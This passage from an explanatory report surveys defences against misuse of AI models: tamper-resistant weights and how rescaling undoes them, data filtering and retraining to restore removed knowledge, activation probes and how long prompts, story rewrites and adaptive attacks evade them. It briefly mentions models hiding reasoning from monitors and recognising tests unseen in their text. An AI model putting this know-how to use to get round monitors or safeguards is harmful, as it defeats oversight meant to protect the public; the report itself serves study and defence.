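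SpecDef worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. After unlearning, fine-tuning normally restored Llama 3.1 8B's biology knowledge in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a strong enough setting, every attempt to restore it broke the model. Before any retraining, SpecDef changed scores on general tests by about one point at most. The method also worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and three more sophisticated training algorithms failed to get around it at strong settings. Weaker settings can instead make training faster.

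The same paper proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of defence. If the defence has raised the largest relevant steepness in the weights to M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model roughly k times larger, without changing what it computes. A steepness of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size. The defender can keep raising M, but the model size the attacker needs grows far more slowly.

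In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the defence required a model about four to ten times as large as the protected one, depending on the defence's strength. In the example with reported timings, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation might deter someone with one graphics card, but probably not the attacker with millions of dollars whom OpenAI imagined.

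The limit applies to more than SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about neural networks, any method that slows training without bound while preserving the model's outputs must change the weight matrices, which the attacker can also change. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of learning can prevent accidents but can't provide security against a capable adversary. They suggest looking at protections outside the training process, such as encryption or hardware that checks what it is running.

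SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, including legitimate fine-tuning. A clinic couldn't adapt the protected model to its own notes, and a language community couldn't teach it an under-resourced language. Such uses are a large part of the reason for publishing weights. A better defence would let the model learn from the clinic's notes but not from instructions for poisoning someone. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work might tie the steepness to particular kinds of data, but an attacker could still try to remove that steepness.

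## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work better?

Unlearning, circuit breaking and SpecDef all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Data filtering removes the material before training, so the model never learns from it. Only the maker of the shared model can do this, because it requires training from scratch. Models built on the shared model then start without that knowledge, and someone who downloads the weights has to teach it to the model rather than uncover it. The case for filtering depends largely on how hard that is.

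### A filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialised material. The researchers trained one model on all the data and filtered text about biological threats out of the data for the others.

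The full filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Another language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications). More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as being about threats. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

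O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklisted terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% in the final portion. The weak filter uses the classifier on the final portion only and removes 4.96% of it. The strong filter is simpler and misses less, but it would also delete a hospital's infection-control leaflet that mentioned pathogens and one other listed term.

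O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. A model can beat the 25% expected from guessing without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

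The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options weren't shown. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking reduced scores more than filtering did. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology on tests that included general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

Those tests leave out the subjects where filtering is most likely to reduce a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology and medical genomics from their general-knowledge scores because both overlap heavily with the questions about threats. A clinic that wants a chatbot to explain a viral infection would need to know how it scores on those subjects.

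### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To test tamper resistance, the researchers trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. They report that the models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of threats, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

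An attack that altered a filtered model's activations was surprisingly effective at raising its multiple-choice score, but it did not raise the model's score when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect the attack taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps would cost a capable attacker little, but they expect the training data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This argument is stronger for knowledge that only specialists can put into words than for public documents that the filter removed, because an attacker can collect those too.

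The models were also small and only moderately knowledgeable. The researchers stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the standard WMDP questions, and they never trained any of the models as chatbots. It is an open question whether a filter holds up as well in a model hundreds of times larger, which can infer much more from the remaining data.

### Dangerous facts supplied in the prompt

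A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the processing of threat-related text whatever its source, and models with both safeguards resisted answering even with the abstract. The combination also did better than either safeguard alone against several other attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstract.

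How much this matters depends on what the attacker gains. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document for the model can also read it. They meant their questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can look up an answer, but not whether they could guide a novice through a difficult paper.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful because it lets the provider control who gets access to sensitive knowledge. The provider could filter the documents containing it out of the training data, keep them in a separate database, and let the model consult that database only for approved users such as vaccine researchers.

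O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biological threats to the filtered training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They think the most likely reason is that biology-sounding text helped the models guess.

### The October 2026 retest

As the BERT-Tiny example showed, two models that give identical answers can relearn at very different speeds. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, and the right answer requires their product to be 1. Weights of 0.1 and 0.1 give the same answers as weights of 0.8 and 0.0125, because both products are 0.01. But one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, raises the product to 0.04 in the first case and to 0.65 in the second, where the large weight makes the small one change quickly.

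Rosati and colleagues tested their theorem that missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning by applying this kind of rescaling to two of the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They retrained the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates, then tested them on 100 others. The table shows averages over three runs, except in the last column, which shows the median.

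| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

With the rescaling, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The last row is just as much of a problem for *Deep Ignorance*, because the slowed model had trained on every document yet took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model did before rescaling. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is missing, and a fair test of any safeguard has to let the attacker rescale the weights first.

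Rosati and colleagues go further and call the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Their experiment doesn't support that, because they sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but never sped up the unfiltered one. An attacker would choose the best rescaling for whichever model they had, and the unfiltered model might then be faster again.

The filtered model also remained behind on new questions, scoring 54.0% against 60.0%. Accuracy on new questions is the better measure, since a model can raise its score on training questions by memorising them. But a score based on 100 questions is typically off by about five points, so the gap could be due to which questions the researchers happened to set aside.

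The two studies also used different training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues used the test questions, including those that a model can answer with shortcuts. The filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, just under the score a model would get on the full benchmark by always choosing the longest answer. Some of the relearning may therefore have been practice at multiple choice, which would help a filtered model catch up without teaching it much biology.

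The retest also provides little evidence about long attacks, because its 293 small updates are a tiny fraction of the original 10,000 steps. It used one learning rate and the simplest optimiser, plain gradient descent on small batches. Developers more often fine-tune with optimisers like Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately and so respond differently to rescaling. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to these runs and this budget.

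Filtering still has a more basic benefit after the retest. Before any retraining, a filtered model knows less, so a user who can only write prompts has to supply the missing facts. But the retest shows that a model that resists one set of attacks for 10,000 steps can't be assumed to resist a better-designed set.

### What the remaining data can teach

Filtering controls which documents a model learns from, but the model can learn the same thing from other documents. That is why a probe could recognise aeroplanes from the internal representations of a classifier retrained without them. Rosati and colleagues saw a similar effect in BERT-Tiny, where general training on language had already taught the model most of what it needed for a news-sorting task. A pretrained copy that had never been trained on the task learned it in about 75 steps, while a copy with random weights failed to learn it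 in 1,000.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in few documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspected that a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. Toxicity also takes no special knowledge, since a model can insult someone using ordinary words. But if a laboratory detail is filtered out, there may be nothing else in the training data that implies it.

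Some knowledge falls between these cases. It consists of patterns that run through a whole field, so removing one part leaves the patterns visible in the rest. Genetic sequences are the best-studied example.

### A genome model trained without human viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA, much as a chatbot is trained on text. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, so that the model would not help anyone design a human virus. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests built to see how well this had worked.

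After brief retraining on some members of a closely related group of viruses, Evo 2 could predict the genome of a member it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Retraining helped much less when the viruses were more distantly related. In one family, 1,000 training steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the unseen branch by about 20%, but it still predicted that branch less well than harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. Close relatives share most of their structure, so excluding one species while keeping its relatives excludes very little. Evo 2's broader exclusion is harder to undo, but an attacker still needs only a few representatives of each group.

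The second test measured how well the model predicted the effects of mutations on a virus's fitness, as measured in laboratory experiments. The score is a rank correlation, which is 0 when the predicted order is unrelated to the true one and 1 when the two match perfectly. Evo 2's own outputs scored 0.034 on the full benchmark before retraining and 0.164 after. Its developers had treated such low initial scores as a sign that the exclusion worked. But a linear probe on the model's hidden layers, without retraining, reached 0.159 on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, about the same as a protein model trained on unfiltered data.

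Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2's hidden layers already contained the excluded knowledge. That is plausible, since viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all others, and the training data included many genes from other organisms. However, the probe was trained on 5,600 mutations with known effects, an advantage the output scores lacked. The researchers also probed Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training on genetic sequences, and Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher. That puts Llama at about 0.10, so a model with no special knowledge of genomes could reach roughly two thirds of Evo 2's score. The remaining third is better evidence of what Evo 2 had learned.

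A third test, on how severely strains of a virus affect mice, showed a similar pattern. The best probe on Evo 2, trained on only 37 examples, reached a correlation of 0.46, 77% higher than Llama's. Retraining Evo 2 improved the result by just 5%. The filter seems to have had little effect on the representation here, although the test covered only one virus.

Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and Evo 2's abilities as not readily exploitable. A rank correlation of 0.159 accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in the mutations' ranking. The result still shows that a developer can't judge a filter by the model's outputs alone, as the unlearning experiments also showed. Defenders could use the same probes, for example to screen requests.

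Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, got a weaker result when they retrained Evo 2 on genomes from 110 human viruses. The model mostly learned those particular genomes. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left for each prediction. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores 4. Median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viruses used for retraining, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 others. That 3.55 was not significantly different from the 3.73 scored by a control model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria.

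The retrained model did learn something more general. Black and colleagues tested whether it could predict which mutations would help a virus absent from all its training data evade antibodies. Its AUROC was 0.59, while the original and control models did no better than guessing. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so anyone interested only in this task would have had no reason to retrain Evo 2. The researchers caution that a single genome model might be useful for many tasks they didn't test, and that a malicious user can tolerate far more failed attempts than a vaccine developer. They also withheld some details of their method because of the risk of misuse.

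These results are compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, which tested text models on facts found mainly in specialised documents and filtered out nearly everything that stated them. Evo 2's filter removed data from one branch of biology, but the model is designed to find patterns that hold across branches. The better a model generalises, the less a filter like Evo 2's is likely to achieve, and the more data a developer would have to remove, which would hinder legitimate work such as vaccine design.

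### Hacking skill in a leading open model

The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering at a far larger scale in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with close to 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. According to the news report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot had reason not to rely on refusals alone, because NIST reports that in a joint British and American evaluation of the previous model, Kimi K3, the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

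In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but offset only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

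Hacking is hard to filter out because it relies so heavily on ordinary programming. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted a model that could fix flaws. Removing the coding material as well would probably have lowered the hacking score much further, but it would also have left the model too weak at programming to be useful.

The cuts may also have come too late to remove what the model already knew. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which suggests that it started from weights already trained on Kimi K3's data. If so, the drop from 90.5% to 81% measures how much hacking skill Moonshot avoided adding in later training, and is only weak evidence about filtering the data from the start, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

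Moonshot's stated aim was also narrower than removing the ability. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, the filter helped with that aim, because DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, above the filtered version of Kimi and below the unfiltered one. But the 81% is the score of the model as released. Its general coding ability is intact, so an attacker with the weights might need only a modest amount of hacking material to make up the remaining 9.5 points.

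## Do monitors that read internal activations catch misuse better than text filters?

Unlearning, circuit breaking and data filtering all change what a model knows or does. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can instead leave the model unchanged and check the activations it computes. An activation monitor, often called a probe, is a small classifier that uses those activations to score how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If the score is high enough, the provider's software can stop the answer or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

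In the notation y = h(g(x)), such a monitor is another head. If the clinic had a hosted chatbot, one head would turn g(x) into the next word and a second would turn the same g(x) into a probability of misuse. Controlling the shared representation and controlling the heads are therefore not entirely separate options. The provider can replace the second head without changing the chatbot, but that head can only use distinctions the backbone has learned.

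In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much of a model its safety classifier can reuse. They retrained only the last layer of an Anthropic language model to label prompts as harmful or not. The resulting classifier detected requests about biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter of the main model's computation. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement, so the shared layers must already have contained most of the information the classifier needed.

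### From token scores to an alarm

A linear monitor scores each token much as the steering example scored prompts, then uses the logistic function to turn the result into a value between 0 and 1. A token can score high by accident, as "kill" might in a question about antibiotics, so the software smooths the scores. One method is an exponential moving average, which gives half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it:

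EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the average starts at 0. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.6 and the probe gives two short messages these invented scores.

| Message | Token scores | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs kill bacteria | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.13, 0.51, 0.31 |
| Help poison my neighbour | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.68, 0.74 |

Each message contains a token that scores 0.9, so both would set off the alarm without smoothing, but with smoothing only the second does, at its third token.

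Training a probe to score individual tokens is awkward when each label covers a whole conversation. If the same innocent opening appears in both harmful and harmless conversations, ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided this by giving more weight to the tokens that already score highest, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also smoothed the scores over 16 tokens during training. More attacks got through when they left out either technique.

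Probes are attractive because they need little computation. By one estimate, a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Almost everyone who writes to a chatbot is harmless, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are attempts at misuse. A monitor that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags will be attempts at misuse.

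The provider could raise the threshold. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05% and the detection rate to 60%, the monitor would stop about 500 harmless conversations a day and miss 40 harmful ones. Alternatively, the provider could keep the low threshold and send the 10,094 flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier. If that classifier confirmed 95% of the real attempts and 1% of the false alarms, the provider would refuse about 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones, and would run the slower classifier on only 1% of its traffic.

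That calculation assumes the two checks make errors independently. If both wrongly flag harmless uses of the word "kill", the second will confirm far more than 1% of the first's false alarms.

### Two stages in production

Cunningham and Peng's group found that a probe with a moving average outperformed a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model, but did worse than one that used 9%. The 2026 study compared a newer probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, with text classifiers that Anthropic had fine-tuned for the same job. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each monitor blocked 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific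 requests more often.

Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, which makes the probe more useful as a second check.

Anthropic built its production system around this result. The probe scores every exchange. If the score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

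| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050 |

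Two versions of *Constitutional Classifiers++* report different headline figures because they describe different rows. The ICLR conference abstract reports a 5.4-fold reduction in computation and a refusal rate of 0.036% for the pair of text classifiers in the third row. The longer preprint reports a reduction of more than 40-fold and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the production system with the probe. Both reductions are relative to the second row. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

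The saving is large and well supported, but the other claimed gains are weaker. Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 0.38% rate of the system it published in 2025. A later version of that design, shown in the first row of the table, refused only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the drop is about a third, and the text-only pair refused even less. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts also doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break, since testers would have found only about 1.7 at the text-only pair's rate.

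No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found an attack on the text-only pair that drew answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find such universal attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI uses the same order of checks for a different problem, unauthorised behaviour by its own AI agents. Its internal system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with activation probes, then uses models to review and investigate what the agents did, and ends with a human response.

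### A harmful request in a million tokens

Probes often fail on inputs unlike those in their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Long prompts were the hardest case. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then placed harmful requests in prompts filled with computer code, some close to a million tokens long.

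The table shows the percentage of attacks each monitor missed. The last column is an overall error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The two Gemini models read the prompt as text.

| Monitor | Very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
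| Attention probe | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

The first row shows how averaging over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request. If each of the request's 100 tokens scores 1 and the other 900,000 tokens score 0, the average is about 0.0001. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The rolling-window probe averages ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which in this example would be 1.

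Keeping the highest score creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt offers many chances for a false alarm. One design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The rolling-window probe flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. A linear probe with a moving average, the method in the worked example, flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

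In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the rolling-window probe performed worse than two of the three Gemini models, although the paper says in one place that its probes perform better than language models. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The error rate fell below that of either monitor alone when the software ran the probe first and consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash only on the roughly 8% of requests where the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Google now runs probes based on this work in Gemini.

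### Locating the harm within a session

A coding agent may work for hours on a mostly legitimate task, so flagging the whole session would do little to help the provider decide when to step in. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at Reflection AI to detect misuse as it happens. The probe reads one layer of the company's Beam model and has about 350,000 trainable parameters. It updates a small memory with each token, so the score for a command can reflect an earlier request.

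The probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, each a single request, action or explanation. In a matched test, probes trained with only one label per session were much worse at finding the harmful passages, though slightly better at picking out the harmful sessions.

The main comparison is with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which read the text of each passage and its context under instructions based on Reflection AI's cyber policy. The 5% and 1% settings are thresholds chosen to flag at most that share of harmless sessions in a separate dataset.

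| Measure (%) | Setting | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 5% | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 5% | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 5% | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 1% | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| Single harmful requests caught | 1% | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Single harmless requests flagged | 1% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 5% | 0.56 | 0.03 |

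The 20-point lead in the first row slightly overstates the probe's advantage because the probe also flagged more harmless passages. The probe still led clearly when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors at equal false-alarm rates. On whole sessions, it had almost no lead at the looser setting but led again at the stricter one. On standalone requests, all three of the study's text monitors did better than the probe when the false-alarm rate had to stay low. They also flagged fewer harmless coding sessions, but they judged each session as a whole, while the probe scored every token.

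These results don't show that activations contain more evidence of misuse than text does, because the probe learned from a million examples labelled by the same process that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 had only its instructions. When Anthropic trained both kinds of monitor for the same task, the two performed about equally well.

The probe also flags some harmful sessions late or not at all. Of 2,828 harmful test sessions, it raised its first flag after the first harmful passage in 795 and never raised one in 168. A late flag can still stop the rest of the session, but in these two groups, about a third of the sessions, the agent could already have done something harmful before any flag.

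The reported 0.6% loss of throughput with 64 simultaneous users depends on giving the probe its own graphics processor. The model in that test ran on four, so adding a fifth for the probe lowers the output per processor by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four, throughput fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. That is still far less overhead than having a second large model read everything.

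### Using a genome model to screen DNA

A monitor can detect only what the backbone represents, so monitoring can conflict with unlearning and data filtering, as the genome model Evo 2 illustrates. In July 2026 researchers trained small probes on Evo 2's activations, without changing the model, to find genes for antimicrobial resistance in genetic material from mixed microbial samples. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.888, and a probe with a simple attention mechanism reached 0.977. Genes that help bacteria cause disease were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.833.

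A public health laboratory could use such a probe as a quick check before more expensive analysis. If Evo 2's developers had removed everything about resistance genes to prevent misuse, they would also have weakened this check. They did leave viruses that infect humans out of the training data, so a similar probe for those viruses would probably have poorer features to work with. The same conflict arises with chatbots, where erasing a model's knowledge of poisons could make requests about poisons harder to recognise from its activations.

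Open weights help the defender here because the laboratory, which wants to inspect the DNA, can run its own copy of Evo 2 with the probe attached. A chatbot monitor, by contrast, has to work against the wishes of the person sending the input.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The Gemini results support this only in part. The rolling-window probe missed fewer ready-made jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but it missed about twice as many attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

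Other results look better partly because the attackers weren't adapting. Reflection AI replayed attacks that an automated system from the security company Gray Swan had used successfully against Beam. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test still had at least one unflagged success. Gray Swan's system had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to what the probe misses. The 2025 Anthropic study has the same limitation, and its researchers warned that a two-stage system could make things worse if attackers can easily fool the first stage, because the better classifier then never checks the conversation. Anthropic's later bounty programme did let people attack the complete system, so it is the strongest evidence so far that such a system can withstand attack.

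A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so the provider has to retrain and retest it whenever the model changes. A downstream developer using an ordinary API can't install a probe, because the API returns text but not activations. The clinic could add its own text filter to such a chatbot but would have to rely on the provider for a probe. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the probe.

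A clean result on a fixed set of tests is also not enough to certify the underlying model. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that an unsafe model can pass checks of both its outputs and its activations.

### Translating activations into words

Despite these weaknesses, providers have a growing reason to monitor activations. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

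An ordinary probe can detect only the kind of harm its training examples cover. A natural language autoencoder is meant to be more open-ended. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its text didn't mention this.

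The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation but doesn't directly require them to be true, so Anthropic checked its audit findings with other methods. By December 2026 the company was basing some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

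## Should the duty fall on the maker of the shared model or on those who build on it?

A safeguard works only if someone is able and obliged to use it. For instance, the provider of a hosted chatbot can monitor its activations, but a clinic that uses the chatbot through an API can't. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how to divide the duty between the maker of the shared model and downstream developers.

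*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls traditional safety engineering "downstream" because it assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. By contrast, safety research on large language models is mostly "upstream", since it looks at what a model might do in any application, such as explain how to make a bomb.

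### The same email can be marketing or fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue for placing the duty downstream. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the model that writes the email has no access to, so a developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails.

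The same problem arises with disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about laboratory work, so a model could be sure it wasn't helping only if it refused all questions about bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should operate where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. An analyst can judge a user's intentions better from hundreds of requests on one account than a model can from a single request. They cite the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the law places a duty on whoever can prevent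 the harm most cheaply.

The essay allows a few exceptions. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever the user does with it, so a model should refuse to make it. The essay first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. But it still considers a blanket refusal to generate nudity worthwhile, because this burdens legitimate users much less than a refusal to write emails.

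That concession makes the dispute about whether the harm prevented by refusing outweighs the benefit lost. Suppose a share p of some kind of request is harmful, each harmful answer does damage H, and each legitimate answer is worth B. Refusing all such requests is worthwhile if pH > (1 − p)B. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, H has to be more than 9,999 times B. A phishing email rarely does that much damage, but detailed help with a pandemic virus could. Nobody knows p or H well for requests about pandemic viruses, so people who accept this rule can still disagree about whether to refuse them.

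In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) similarly replies that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

The premise that a model lacks context has also weakened since 2024. A coding agent that works for hours has access to files, instructions and the results of its own earlier actions, and a monitor can use all of them. But a careful criminal can still split a task between accounts so that no single session reveals the purpose of the work.

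### Flaws that downstream developers can't reach

The maker is usually the least cost avoider for hidden flaws in the backbone. The clinic knows its patients, but it can't inspect the weights of a rented model and may lack the skill to inspect downloaded ones. Its ordinary tests wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger either. Even if each downstream developer could find such a flaw, a thousand of them would have to repeat work that the maker could do once.

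Some abilities are also dangerous in nearly any context, and a duty on downstream developers does nothing if the developer is the attacker. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries. Someone could introduce harmful behaviour at each stage, and a long chain makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, correctly, that an email scanner works without the attacker's cooperation, but someone other than the model's developer has to pay for the scanner. They accept that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and that developers have a moral duty to bear some of it because they profit from the beneficial uses.

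### What a restriction costs biologists

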